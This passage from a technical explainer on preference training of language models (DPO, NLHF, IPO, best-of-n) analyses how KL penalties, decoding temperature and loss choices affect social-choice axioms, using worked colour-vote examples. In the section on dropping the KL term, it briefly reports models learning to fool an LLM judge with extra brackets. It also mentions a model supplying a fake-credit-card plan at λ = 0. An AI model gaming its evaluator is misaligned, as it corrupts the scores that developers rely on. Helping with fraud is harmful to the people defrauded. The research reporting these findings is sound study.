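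Two stages of DPO still differ from one stage on the pooled votes. If two groups of equal size cast identical votes, pooling them leaves the optimum unchanged, while training on each group in turn has the same effect as halving β. The result also assumes that the second stage uses the first stage's policy as its reference. If the developer goes back to the original ρ, the second optimum does not depend on the first group's votes.

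NLHF is not commutative, because its factor exp(P(y ≻ π)/τ) depends on how often each response beats the policy's own responses. The same votes can therefore move the policy in different directions depending on where it starts.

Holliday and colleagues prove this with an example in which the reference is uniform over Red, Blue and Green. Three annotators in one group rank Red > Blue > Green, Blue > Green > Red, and Green > Red > Blue. The other group is a single annotator who ranks Red > Blue > Green. The three-person group's majorities form a symmetric cycle, so when that group goes first, the policy stays uniform and the single annotator alone determines the result. At τ = 0.5, the result is about 58% Red, 25% Blue and 17% Green.

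If the single annotator goes first, the cycle no longer cancels out. Red is now the most common answer, which helps Green, because Green beats Red in the three-person group, and hurts Blue, because Blue loses to Red. The final policy is about 59% Red, 22% Blue and 19% Green.

With a real base model and a smaller τ, the effect can be very large. Holliday and colleagues split the annotators for one CoVal prompt into two groups and took ρ from Mistral Nemo. The model gave response *a* nearly all the probability, and gave *b*, *c* and *d* about 2.5 × 10⁻²³, 1.9 × 10⁻²⁶ and 7.9 × 10⁻²¹. At τ = 0.01, exact NLHF training on the first group and then the second gives *d* a probability of almost 1, while training on the same votes in the reverse order gives *b* a probability of almost 1.

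They found such violations in about a fifth of the CoVal profiles. A developer may want order-dependence, for instance when a final round of safety training should take priority over earlier rounds. But if the two stages represent two groups of people with equal claims, the training order gives one group an advantage that neither agreed to. DPO lets the developer set priorities openly by choosing a smaller β for the stage that should count for more.

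### Training without a KL term

Some recent developers leave out the KL penalty. Ackermann and colleagues name the model families GLM-4.5 and OLMo, whose 2025 recipes drop it for tasks with rule-based rewards, such as a check that a mathematical answer is correct. Other developers, including the Kimi team, kept the penalty for stability. Lambert reports that most RLHF implementations still penalized divergence from a reference model as of 2026.

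Ackermann and colleagues' results suggest why practice differs between the two kinds of reward. They trained small Qwen 2.5 models on school maths problems with and without the penalty. When a rule checked the answers, the 0.5B model reached 52.1% accuracy without the penalty and 44.2% with it. When another language model judged the answers, the 1.5B model fell from 37.5% before training to 1.9% without the penalty, but rose to 55.5% with it. Without the penalty, models learned to fool the judge, for instance by adding extra brackets. With learned rewards for general instructions, the penalty also improved the win rate at all three model sizes.

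Ackermann and colleagues got better results with another remedy, *gradient regularization*, than with a penalty towards ρ. It steers training away from policies where a small change in the model's parameters would change the reward sharply. On the general instructions, it raised the 3B model's win rate to 59.2%, compared with 52.8% with the KL penalty and 44.2% with neither. If developers adopt it for human feedback, the formula for π will no longer describe their models, and ρ will no longer appear in the objective.

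In theory, removing the reference model would restore neutrality. With no penalty, the best policy always gives the highest-reward response, whatever ρ favours. Similarly, deleting ρ from DPO's loss gives the same policy, on a fixed list of candidates, as DPO with a uniform reference. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (2026) describes SimPO as one of several reference-free objectives.

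In practice, the starting model still matters, mainly because reinforcement learning can only reward responses that the model generates. According to *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026), when the reward is sparse, a model does not explore or learn behaviours that have low probability in the base model. Rewarding intermediate steps can help, because the model can then approach the unlikely behaviour gradually.

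Cha and Cho (2025), in *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation*, call this the sampling trap. They study distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a larger one and tends to lose the larger model's rarer behaviours. In their experiments with the SmolLM2 family, preference training after distillation led to much lower rewards than preference training before it. They also describe a learning trap, in which the KL penalty on a response grows without limit as its probability under ρ approaches zero.

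The sampling trap is probably the more serious of the two, because the penalty grows only logarithmically as a response becomes less likely under ρ. Suppose ρ gives a response a probability of 10⁻¹². Moving the policy entirely to that response incurs a penalty of about 2.8 points of reward at β = 0.1, which a strong preference could outweigh. But a training run that drew ten million responses from ρ would have only a one in 100,000 chance of including it. Removing the penalty would not change that chance.

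Training a model on its own outputs also tends to keep it near its starting point. Lambert describes work by Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, who found that among the policies that solve a new task, reinforcement learning favours those with a small KL divergence from the original model, even without an explicit penalty. Supervised training on fixed examples moved the model further, and the difference depended on whether the training data came from the model itself.

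Holliday and colleagues saw a similar contrast when they trained real models on CoVal profiles. DPO, which learns from a fixed set of comparisons, closely matched its formula. For NLHF they used Nash-MD, which trains on responses drawn from the model. It mostly matched the theory but had some extreme outliers. In some of these, exact NLHF would give nearly all the probability to a response that the annotators strongly supported but the starting model, ρ, almost never produced. Nash-MD instead moved the probability to another response that was more likely under ρ. Sampling may not fully explain this, since the match often got worse when the model was made to explore more. But on those prompts, ρ influenced the outcome more than the KL term in the objective accounts for.

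## Sampling temperature and other decoding choices

Training sets the policy's probabilities, and a *decoding rule* turns them into the text that users read. Models usually draw one token at a time from an adjusted distribution. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) describes the common adjustments. Sampling temperature T sharpens or flattens the distribution, top-k sampling keeps only the k most likely tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the most likely tokens up to a total probability of p. Dividing by a temperature of zero is impossible, so software usually treats T = 0 as *greedy decoding*, which always takes the most likely token.

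An axiom about lotteries therefore applies to a model together with its settings. Suppose each colour is a single token. With a uniform reference and β = 1, Green is the policy's least likely answer in the colour vote, so top-k sampling with k = 2 removes it and the result satisfies ex post efficiency. But if the reference model answers Green 80% of the time, the same setting removes Blue, the majority's favourite, and raises Green from 50% to 63%. Users can't always change these settings. Some commercial services accept no temperature at all, according to Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*

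### Lowering T is no substitute for lowering β

When the model makes a single choice, temperature raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales:

**π_T(y) ∝ ρ(y)^(1/T) exp(r(y)/(βT)).**

Lowering β gives the reward more weight relative to the reference model, while lowering T sharpens the effect of both. With a uniform reference model, the two changes are interchangeable because the policy depends on β and T only through their product, βT. The table shows how they differ when the reference model answers Green 80% of the time.

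| | Red | Blue | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = 1, T = 1 | 29% | 21% | 50% |
| β = 0.5, T = 1 | 52% | 28% | 19% |
| β = 1, T = 0.5 | 22% | 12% | 65% |
| β → 0, T = 1 | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| β = 1, T → 0 | 0 | 0 | 100% |

As T approaches zero, the model always gives the policy's most probable response, which here is Green, although all five annotators prefer Red. The "temperature-zero regret" that Kang studies is easy to misread because it concerns the response with the highest *reward*, which is Red, rather than the trained model's response at T = 0.

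The formula also shows that π_T is the policy that training would have produced with a KL coefficient of βT and a reference proportional to ρ^(1/T). So if an axiom, such as monotonicity, holds for every β and every reference with positive probabilities, it also holds at any temperature above zero, as long as the model makes a single choice.

Comparisons with the original ρ are less secure. At temperature T, response a has a higher lift than b exactly when

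r(a) − r(b) > β(1 − T) log(ρ(b)/ρ(a)).

At T = 1, the right side is zero and the lift ranks a and b in the same order as the reward. As T approaches zero, the condition becomes that a is more probable than b. In the example, the lift ranks Red above Green only when T is above about 0.26.

Low temperature can also undo the guarantee that annotators prefer the policy to its reference at least half the time, which holds when the developer draws the compared pairs from ρ. Fit the colour reward to such pairs, with Green again at 80%, and set β = 2. The policy gives Red 29%, Blue 10% and Green 60%, and annotators prefer its answers to those of ρ 59% of the time. Under greedy decoding it always answers Green, and the figure drops to 44%. (If the developer also decodes the old model greedily, it too always answers Green, and the two tie.)

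To change β after training, one needs the reference model as well. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, show that the policy for β/λ is proportional to

ρ(y) (π(y)/ρ(y))^λ.

This formula raises the lift to a power and leaves ρ unchanged, so λ = 2 reproduces the second row of the table. Their method applies the formula to each token, which only approximates applying it to whole responses, and it doubles decoding time and memory because both models have to run. When they asked Zephyr-7B for help making a fake credit card, it gave a plan at λ = 0, refused at λ = 1, and began to lose coherence at λ = 10.

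### Temperature acts on tokens

A response is usually many tokens long, and temperature rescales the probabilities separately at each step. This can change the order of whole responses.

Suppose the first token is A with probability 0.6 or B with probability 0.4. A leads to ten equally likely endings and B leads to one. At T = 1, the response that starts with B has probability 0.40, and each of the other ten has 0.06. At T = 0.1, the first token is A about 98% of the time, but the ten endings remain equally likely because lowering the temperature doesn't change probabilities that are already equal. Each of those ten responses has probability 0.10, and the response that starts with B has 0.02.

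*Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives the general formula. With α = 1/T, a response whose original probability was p(y) is sampled with probability p(y)^α divided by the product of the normalizing constants from every step. Those constants depend on the path. Here the second step's constant is 1 after B and 10 × 0.1¹⁰, or one billionth, after A. Dividing by it makes A's ten endings a billion times more likely, relative to B's ending, than sharpening the distribution over whole responses would.

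In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Karan and Du (2025) point out that lowering the temperature is not equivalent to sharpening the distribution over whole responses, although it is commonly thought to be. Low temperature favours tokens that lead to many individually unlikely endings, while whole-response sharpening favours tokens that lead to a few likely ones. Greedy decoding can therefore miss the policy's most probable response, as it does in this example.

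The difference matters for the axioms, because the argument that monotonicity survives any temperature covers only a single choice. Take three answers, "Dark red", "Dark green" and "Blue", so that the model first writes either "Dark" or "Blue". There are eleven annotators:

- five rank Dark red, Blue, Dark green
- five rank Blue, Dark red, Dark green
- one ranks Dark green, Dark red, Blue

The reference model gives Dark red a probability of 8%, Dark green 76% and Blue 16%, and β = 1. The last annotator then moves Dark red to first place and changes nothing else.

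| | Dark red | Dark green | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| T = 1, before | 28% | 24% | 48% |
| T = 1, after | 36% | 13% | 51% |
| Greedy, before | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| Greedy, after | 0 | 0 | 100% |

At T = 1, Dark red gains probability when an annotator ranks it higher, as monotonicity requires. But Dark green loses more than Dark red gains, so the probability of starting with "Dark" drops from 52% to 49%. Greedy decoding (T = 0) then starts with "Blue", so the annotator's higher ranking of Dark red removes it from the output. Dark red also falls at T = 0.1, from 57% to 41%. The proof by Holliday and colleagues that DPO satisfies monotonicity applies to the policy's own probabilities and doesn't carry over to the same model at a low temperature.

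Sharpening whole responses would avoid this, but it is hard to do. Karan and Du approximate it by repeatedly rewriting a response from a random point onwards and accepting or rejecting each new version based on its probability. According to *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test Time Sharpening LLMs* (2026), the available samplers do not accurately reproduce the intended distribution with realistic amounts of compute.

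### Sharpening a lottery that was already right

Some lotteries satisfy an axiom only because their probabilities have particular values. Brandt gives an example with three candidates in a cycle. Everyone prefers a to b, b beats c by a margin of 1/3, and c beats a by a margin of 2/3. A margin is the share of voters on one side minus the share on the other. The maximal lottery picks a with probability 1/6, b with probability 1/3, and c with probability 1/2, and no other lottery beats it.

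Suppose a developer trains a model to follow this lottery exactly and then serves it at T = 0.5. Squaring the probabilities and rescaling gives (1, 4, 9)/14. Against this new lottery, b has an expected margin of

−1 × 1/14 + 1/3 × 9/14 = 1/7,

so a model that always answered b would win about 57% of comparisons. At T = 0 the model always answers c, and b beats it two times out of three. Flattening does damage too. At T = 2, a beats the lottery by about 0.06.

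A sampling temperature other than 1 changes a lottery unless the lottery gives equal probability to every candidate it uses. When there is a Condorcet winner, temperature does not change the maximal lottery, because all the probability is on that winner. It does change the lottery in uneven cycles, where a maximal lottery has to randomize and gives the candidates unequal probabilities.

Changing the temperature can also break strategy-proofness. Proportional Borda, which gives Red, Blue and Green probabilities in the ratio 7 : 6 : 2, is strategy-proof. One could try to train a model towards it with a method from *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), using Borda scores as the rewards. The method divides each reward by the outcome's current probability and aims to make final probabilities proportional to rewards. But sampling at T = 0.5 changes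 the ratio to 49 : 36 : 4. A Blue-first annotator can then raise Blue's probability from 40% to 44% by falsely ranking Green above Red. The annotator benefits if they value Green at nothing and Red at less than about 0.38 of Blue.

Foster tested whether models can follow stated probabilities by asking six of them to choose between two letters, with probabilities from 1% to 99%. None did so reliably without a tool. Showing the models their own earlier choices didn't solve the problem, but giving them access to a random-number generator helped a great deal.

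An auditor who pools samples from differently worded prompts could mistake answers determined by the wording for a fair lottery. In one of Foster's games, equilibrium play meant choosing each of two actions half the time. When Gemma 4 reasoned before answering, it chose the first-listed action in all 1,440 replies. Its overall split was still 50–50, but only because Foster listed each action first in half the prompts.

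### Best-of-n sampling

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, derive the lottery that results when best-of-n sampling picks the highest-reward response out of n draws from the reference model. Let F(y) be the probability that a single draw has a reward no higher than y's, and F⁻(y) the probability that its reward is strictly lower. If no two responses tie, y is returned when all n draws score no higher than y and at least one of them is y itself, which has probability

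F(y)ⁿ − F⁻(y)ⁿ.

For the colour vote with a uniform reference and n = 4, Green wins only if all four draws are Green, which has probability 1/81 (about 1%). Blue wins with probability 15/81 (about 19%) and Red with probability 65/81 (about 80%).

Only the reward's ranking and ρ appear in this formula. The fitted colour reward and the version with Red's score raised to 3 therefore give the same best-of-n lottery, although they led to very different KL-regularized policies. With majority labels, the KL-regularized policy depended on when the developer stopped fitting, but the best-of-n lottery does not. It gives Blue 80%, Red 19% and Green 1%. A test of the reward's ranking is therefore far more informative about a system that uses best-of-n than about one that uses reinforcement learning.

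Best-of-n even satisfies an axiom that the KL-regularized policy violates. Suppose every annotator ranks every response and the reward follows the Borda ranking, so no response can overtake x when a new annotator ranks x first. Let L be the total probability under ρ of the responses ranked below x. Then x's probability is

(L + ρ(x))ⁿ − Lⁿ,

which never falls as L grows. Positive involvement therefore holds, and the same reasoning covers negative involvement and monotonicity.

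A drawback of best-of-n is that it treats a one-vote lead the same as a landslide. It is also not strategy-proof. If an annotator who ranks Blue first falsely ranks Green above Red, Red and Blue tie on Borda score, and with a random tie-break Blue's probability rises from 19% to 49%.

Best-of-n also keeps the policy closer to its default than a small β does. A response must appear among the n draws to be selected, so best-of-n can raise its probability by at most a factor of n. Some CoVal candidates had a probability of around 10⁻¹⁰ under the reference model, so making one of them a likely answer would take billions of draws.

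*The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) gives the lift as n qⁿ⁻¹ when every individual response is very unlikely, where q is the response's quantile, the share of ρ's responses that score no higher. This is the KL-regularized formula with log q in place of the reward and β = 1/(n − 1), so best-of-n behaves like ordinary training on a reward whose margins depend only on rank.

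Beirami and colleagues prove that, when the response with the higher reward wins, the best-of-n policy beats the reference at most n/(n + 1) of the time, which is 80% for n = 4. In the colour vote, with ties counted as half a win, best-of-4 beats the uniform reference 76% of the time according to the reward but only 62% of the time according to the annotators.

*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) studies a compromise that picks one of the n draws at random, with higher-reward draws more likely to be picked. As n grows, its output approaches the KL-regularized policy. The size of the reward gaps then matters again, and the argument for positive involvement no longer applies.

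### Exact strings or meanings?

One can assign probabilities to exact texts, as Maura-Rivero and colleagues do, or to meanings. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, convert the first into the second with a *collapsing function*. It puts "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" in one class and adds up their probabilities. In practice, they sample many answers at T = 1 and have another language model reduce each to a short form.

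The most likely answer can depend on whether we count strings or meanings. In the earlier example with one response at 0.40 and ten at 0.06, if the one is "Red" and the ten are different wordings of "Blue", then Red is the most likely string, but Blue is the more likely meaning, by 60% to 40%. Sharpening over whole responses would make the model answer Red almost every time, only because Red has a single wording. Token-level temperature instead gives Blue 98% at T = 0.1, so the reordering is an advantage here.

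That depends on where the wordings diverge. If the ten versions of "Blue" began with ten different tokens, a low token-level temperature would also favor Red. A low temperature may therefore favor the more common meaning when the model tends to open with the answer, but not when it tends to open with a variable phrase such as "Well" or "Honestly".

If all wordings of an answer have the same reward, training multiplies their total probability by a factor that doesn't depend on how many wordings there are, and sampling at T = 1 preserves this. Best-of-n has the same property. At temperatures other than T = 1, the result depends on how finely the language divides an answer into wordings. Decoding at those temperatures therefore violates clone independence by itself, in addition to the violation that Halpern and colleagues describe in fitting the reward.

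Temperature still matters when responses are grouped by meaning. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) counted the travel destinations that models produced for two personas at each of three airports. In all six settings, raising the temperature from 0.1 to 1 increased the entropy of the distribution and reduced the share of the top five destinations.

The probabilities of meanings are also more informative for some models than for others. Nakkiran and colleagues found that base models are well calibrated on factual questions when they answer in a word or a sentence. For example, among questions where the leading answer has 70% of the probability, that answer is right about 70% of the time. Instruction tuning with reinforcement learning broke this calibration, and so did asking the model to reason step by step before answering. So a base model's 70% for an answer is some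 evidence that the answer is right, but the trained policy's 70% may mainly reflect the reward and β.

The ranking of two responses can also depend on whether their probabilities are adjusted for length. Suppose one response has 10 tokens with a probability of 0.5 each, and another has 40 tokens with a probability of 0.8 each. The short one has a total probability of about 0.00098 and the long one 0.00013, so the model writes the short one about seven times as often. Researchers sometimes divide the log-probability by the number of tokens so that long responses aren't penalized. This would rank the long response first, but the adjusted score no longer measures how often users see each text. Holliday and colleagues therefore use the probability of the full sequence, since their candidates are complete responses.

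Temperature also changes the effect of length. Suppose each step has only two possible tokens. At T = 0.5, token probabilities of 0.5 in the short response stay the same, while each 0.8 in the long response rises to 0.94. This makes the long response about 90 times as likely as the short one. A developer who lowers the temperature to make answers more reliable may therefore also shift the model towards long, predictable answers, whether or not any annotator preferred them.

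## Direct preference optimization: a policy without an explicit reward

A developer who uses DPO never fits a reward, but anyone who has both the trained model and the reference model can recover one from them. An auditor with access to both can therefore test the reward as well as the policy.

### The implicit reward

The best policy for a reward r is π(y) = ρ(y) exp(r(y)/β)/Z. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

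r(y) = β log(π(y)/ρ(y)) + β log Z.

In the Bradley–Terry model Z cancels, and the probability that an annotator prefers a to b becomes

σ(β log(π(a)/ρ(a)) − β log(π(b)/ρ(b))).

DPO trains the policy to make the annotators' votes as likely as possible under this formula. The quantity β log(π(y)/ρ(y)) is called the *implicit reward* of y.

As before, the votes determine a reward only up to a constant for each prompt. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, every family of rewards that differ only by such constants includes one with the form above, the one for which Z = 1. Writing the reward in terms of the policy therefore doesn't exclude any of these families. The table shows the result for the colour vote with a uniform reference.

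| | Red | Blue | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted reward, with Blue set to 0 | 0.305 | 0 | −1.241 |
| Implicit reward at β = 1 | 0.431 | 0.126 | −1.115 |
| Implicit reward at β = 0.1 | 0.105 | −0.200 | −1.441 |

The gaps between colours are the same in every row, but the zero point moves. Blue's implicit reward is positive at β = 1 and negative at β = 0.1, although the votes are the same, so you can't tell from its sign whether the annotators liked Blue. Implicit rewards also can't be compared across prompts, because each prompt has its own constant.

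During training, each comparison pushes the probability of the preferred response up and that of the other response down. The size of the push is proportional to a weight, σ(implicit reward of the loser − implicit reward of the winner). At the start, π equals ρ, so all implicit rewards are zero and the weight is 0.5 for every comparison. Once the preferred response's implicit reward is higher by 3, the weight is about 0.05. The weight never reaches zero, which causes problems when every vote on a pair goes the same way.

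### The exact optimum

Holliday and colleagues work out the policy that DPO would reach with perfect optimization and no restrictions on the model. Write u(y) = (π(y)/ρ(y))^β, which is the exponential of the implicit reward. The DPO objective is then the ordinary Bradley–Terry log-likelihood with u as the strengths. When the votes meet the condition in Ford's theorem, the best strengths are unique up to a common factor. The probabilities must sum to one, which fixes that factor, so

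**π(y) ∝ ρ(y) u(y)^(1/β),**

where u(y) is the Bradley–Terry strength of y. Since u(y) = exp(r(y)), this is the lottery that a developer would get by fitting a reward and then optimizing it with a KL penalty.

Rafailov and colleagues derived the equivalence for annotators who follow the Bradley–Terry model, but people who disagree usually don't. The colour vote, for example, does not fit the model. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, prove that the equivalence holds even then, provided that a best-fitting reward exists. The Bradley–Terry loss of any reward equals the DPO loss of its best policy, so if one minimizes its loss, the other does too. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) likewise finds that the two methods share a solution when the reward model and the policy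 are flexible enough, though they approach it along different paths and at different speeds.

In the ideal case, leaving out the explicit reward changes what an auditor can inspect but not the resulting policy, so everything derived earlier for the RLHF policy also holds for DPO. In particular, when annotators rank all the responses, the implicit reward orders them by Borda score. The policy's probabilities follow the same order if the reference model is uniform.

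### One more vote for the Borda winner

Because of this result, people often describe DPO as a form of Borda voting, but Holliday and colleagues show that this description fails when a new voter joins.

Suppose a sixth annotator joins the colour vote and ranks Red first, Green second and Blue last. Red was already the Borda winner, and the new ranking increases its lead over both other colours. To see the effect on the policy, suppose β = 0.1 and the reference model is 4.4 million times as likely to answer Green as to answer Red or Blue.

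| | Red | Blue | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borda score, five annotators | 7 | 6 | 2 |
| Borda score, six annotators | 9 | 6 | 3 |
| Strength, five annotators | 1.357 | 1 | 0.289 |
| Strength, six annotators | 2.130 | 1 | 0.469 |
| Policy, five annotators | 53% | 2% | 45% |
| Policy, six annotators | 46% | under 1% | 54% |

All six annotators prefer Red to Green, and the new one ranks Red first. Yet the new ballot lowers Red's probability and makes Green the most likely answer, because it reduces the ratio of Red's strength to Green's from 4.69 to 4.54. At β = 0.1, the policy raises this ratio to the tenth power, so the odds of Red against Green fall by 28%.

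The new ballot adds the verdicts Red over Green, Red over Blue, and Green over Blue. If the sixth annotator had given only the two verdicts about Red, Red's strength would have risen to 6.0 times Green's. Adding the verdict for Green over Blue lowers that ratio to 4.5.

In a Borda count, the same ballot adds two votes for Red and one for Green, so Red's lead over Green grows from five votes to six. The Bradley–Terry fit instead depends on the share of contests each response wins, and it measures strength on roughly a log-odds scale. Red's share rises from 70% to 75% and Green's from 20% to 25%. Green's increase is larger in log-odds, so Green gains slightly on Red.

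Whether Red's probability falls depends on the reference model ρ, because Red's probability also rises a lot relative to Blue's. With a uniform reference and β = 1, the new ballot raises Red's probability from 51% to 59%. It falls only when ρ makes Blue so unlikely that Red and Green share nearly all the probability.

Holliday and colleagues use this idea to prove that DPO violates positive involvement at every β. Their example starts with three annotators. Adding a fourth, who ranks response a first, lowers the strength of a from about 3.14 times that of b to exactly 3 times. If ρ divides nearly all its probability equally between a and b, the probability of a must then fall. Reversing every ballot gives a violation of negative involvement, in which a response becomes more likely because an added annotator ranked it last.

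The effect can be large on real ballots. For one CoVal prompt, with Mistral Nemo as the reference model and β = 0.1, adding one annotator who ranks response *b* first lowers the probability of *b* from 0.874 to 0.268. The reference model had given *b* a probability of only 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁴ and nearly all the rest to response *c*, so *b* needed about 24 times the strength of *c* to be as probable as *c*. The drop multiplies the odds against *b* by 19. Because the policy raises strengths to the tenth power, *b* needs to lose only about a quarter of its strength relative to some rival to produce this drop.

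For another prompt, *b* is the default, and the reference model, Qwen2.5-7B, gives it nearly all of the probability. An annotator who ranks *b* last raises the policy's probability of *b* from 0.07 to 0.999.

Holliday and colleagues found only negligible violations by DPO in the CoVal data when the reference was uniform. In that case, at β = 0.1, the response with the highest strength usually has almost all the probability, and one ballot rarely changes that. The large violations come from prompts where a strong default and a strong preference nearly cancel, so a slight shift in the fit can change the outcome.

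### Moving a response up is safe

DPO does satisfy monotonicity, for every β and every reference model. When an existing annotator moves x up and changes nothing else, only verdicts about x change, and they all change in its favour. Involvement instead concerns a new ballot, which also adds verdicts about the other responses, such as Green over Blue.

The proof breaks the move into single changes, each of which adds a verdict for x or removes one against it. Holliday and colleagues then apply a theorem by Noothigattu, Peters and Procaccia that no such change lowers the strength of x relative to any other response. The probability of x therefore cannot fall.

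This gives a more precise reading of both axioms. A current annotator who wants Red to be more likely can safely rank it higher. Someone who wants the same but has not yet voted might do better by not voting, or by comparing Red with the other colours but not Green with Blue.

### A loss that respects new voters

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues fixed the problem with a different loss function. Their method, *identity preference optimization* (IPO), maximizes the probability that an annotator prefers the policy's response to a sampled rival, minus a KL penalty with coefficient τ. The reward is the response's share of wins, with no conversion to log-odds. IPO trains the policy so that log(π/ρ) is higher for the preferred response than for the other one by 1/(2τ), and it penalizes the square of any deviation.

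Individual comparisons of the same pair can point in opposite directions, so the optimum is an average. Suppose n annotators rank all m responses and the developer samples the pairs evenly. Holliday and colleagues show that the optimum is then

π(y) ∝ ρ(y) exp(B(y)/(τmn)),

where B(y) is the Borda score. This is proportional Borda with η = 1/(τmn). For a fixed group of annotators, moving a response up raises its Borda score and lowers or leaves unchanged the others, so monotonicity holds.

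Positive involvement can still fail, because a new annotator increases n and so reduces the weight of each vote. Suppose four annotators rank Red, Blue, Green, and a fifth ranks Red, Green, Blue. Adding the fifth lowers Red's average lead over Green from 2 votes per annotator to 1.8. The odds of Red against Green therefore fall, and Red's probability also falls if ρ almost never produces Blue.

Borda-IPO, the variant that Holliday and colleagues propose, keeps η fixed. The developer computes the Borda scores in one pass through the data, then trains the policy so that the gap in log(π/ρ) between any two responses equals η times the gap in their scores. The policy can meet all these targets at once, so the lowest possible loss is zero, and only proportional Borda achieves it. A new annotator who ranks x first raises x's lead over each rival by at least one vote, so the odds of x against that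 rival rise by a factor of at least exp(η), whatever ρ is.

The table again uses the original colour vote and the sixth annotator who ranks Red, Green, Blue. It shows how much each method multiplies the odds of Red against Green. The settings for IPO and Borda-IPO are chosen to give the same starting figure.

| | Five annotators | Six annotators |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, β = 0.1 | 5.2 million | 3.7 million |
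| IPO, τ = 1/45 | 3.3 million | 3.3 million |
| Borda-IPO, η = 3 | 3.3 million | 66 million |

Borda-IPO satisfies monotonicity and both involvement axioms, and like DPO it gives the same result when two training stages are run in either order. A drawback of a fixed η, shown in the last column, is that the default restrains the policy less as more people vote. Like any rule based on Borda scores, Borda-IPO also fails Condorcet consistency.

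### Where the equivalence with reward training breaks

The exact rule assumes that a best fit exists, that the policy can be any distribution, and that training finds the optimum. Each assumption can fail, and DPO and reward-based training then go wrong in different ways.

When Red and Blue are the only two responses and the vote for Red is unanimous, no finite Bradley–Terry rewards fit the vote, so DPO pushes Blue's probability towards zero whatever β is. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues note that KL regularization gets weaker as preferences become more deterministic.

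This problem can arise even when people disagree. If 80% of people prefer Red, there is a 51% chance that three random annotators will all choose it, and in a dataset with a single label per pair, every pair looks unanimous. A response that appears once and loses has no wins, so its ideal reward is minus infinity. Such responses are common when there are many possible responses and few comparisons.

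Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues trained small policies on three responses, using one comparison per pair, with all comparisons consistent with a single ranking. DPO converged to always giving the top response in all ten repetitions at every regularization strength they tried. IPO stayed near the uniform reference when the regularization strength, τ, was high. With two responses and a unanimous vote, IPO's optimum gives the winner a probability of 62% at τ = 1 and 99.3% at τ = 0.1, so τ still controls how far the policy moves from the reference.

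In theory, a separate reward model has the same problem, since its ideal rewards are also infinite. In practice, developers regularize it and stop training early, so the gap between the two responses' rewards stays finite. If the fitted gap is five points and the reference is uniform, the losing response has a probability of 0.7% at β = 1 and 27% at β = 5. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues therefore attribute RLHF policies' closeness to their reference to the underfitted reward model. A DPO developer can also stop early, but then the number of training steps determines how far the policy moves, and β no longer has a clear meaning.

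**Responses nobody compared.** *Beyond RLHF* (2025) points out that the DPO loss has no explicit penalty for moving away from ρ. The reference model enters only through the ratios for the responses in each pair. If annotators compare Red only with Blue, the loss determines the odds between those two but not Green's share, which could be 1% or 90%. In reward-based training, the reward model also scores Green, and the KL penalty covers every response. The paper cites Song and colleagues, who showed that DPO can give probability to responses the reference model would never produce. The paper's own proposal includes a preference loss with a separate KL term.

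**DPO can make preferred responses less likely.** Suppose the reference model answers Red 40% of the time, Blue 40% and Green 20%, and the annotators prefer Red to Blue. The table gives two policies with the same DPO loss on that comparison.

| | Red | Blue | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| One trained policy | 60% | 20% | 20% |
| Another trained policy | 30% | 10% | 60% |

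In both trained policies, Red is three times as likely as Blue, but in the second, the preferred answer has become less likely than it was before training. Researchers call this *likelihood displacement*. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) reviews several studies that found it in practice or derived it from the training dynamics.

A single DPO training step can lower the probability of the preferred response. The step is meant to raise the log-probability of that response and lower that of the other, but a language model computes both with the same parameters. If the two texts are similar, the change that lowers one can also lower the other, by more than the intended increase.

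Displacement does not contradict monotonicity, because monotonicity compares the ideal policies for two sets of votes, while displacement is a change in a trained policy from its starting point. A test of the lift does not detect displacement in this example, since Red's lift is still three times Blue's. Detecting it requires checking the probabilities, including the probability of answers that were not among the candidates.

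A real language model has far fewer parameters than there are possible responses, so it can express only some of the possible implicit rewards, which may not include the optimum. Gopalan and colleagues prove that, given unlimited votes from a true Bradley–Terry reward, DPO picks the closest reward that the model can express. Pairs that annotators compared more often count for more in determining which reward is closest.

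They give an example with three responses, which we can call Red, Blue and Green. The true rewards are 2 for Red, 3 for Blue and 1 for Green, and the policy starts uniform. The model has one adjustable number, θ, and gives Red, Blue and Green probabilities proportional to exp(θ), exp(−θ) and 1. It can therefore raise Red's probability only by lowering Blue's. Nearly all the comparisons are between Red and Green. To match them, DPO has to raise Red's probability above Green's by the right amount, which makes θ positive and lowers the probability of Blue, the best response.

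Reward-based training uses the same one-parameter policy but starts from the correct rewards, and it moves the policy in the opposite direction. The table gives both results at β = 10.

| | Red | Blue | Green | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 2.00 |
| After DPO | 36.7% | 30.1% | 33.2% | 1.97 |
| After reward-based training | 31.7% | 35.0% | 33.3% | 2.02 |

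DPO has made the policy worse than its starting point, even though the votes contain no noise and every annotator follows the same reward. If annotators had compared all three pairs equally often, DPO would have moved the policy towards Blue. A flexible model would avoid this problem because it could fit all three pairs regardless of how often each was compared.

The example is artificial, and the theory behind it is most accurate when β is large and the policy stays near ρ. Still, it shows a second way the choice of pairs can affect the result. Uneven sampling changes the compromise when annotators disagree, and in a restricted model it can change the outcome even when they all agree on the underlying reward. A restricted model can also violate unanimity. If log(π/ρ) is linear in given features of the text, DPO fits a linear reward, and Ge and colleagues showed that such a fit can reverse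 a unanimous preference.

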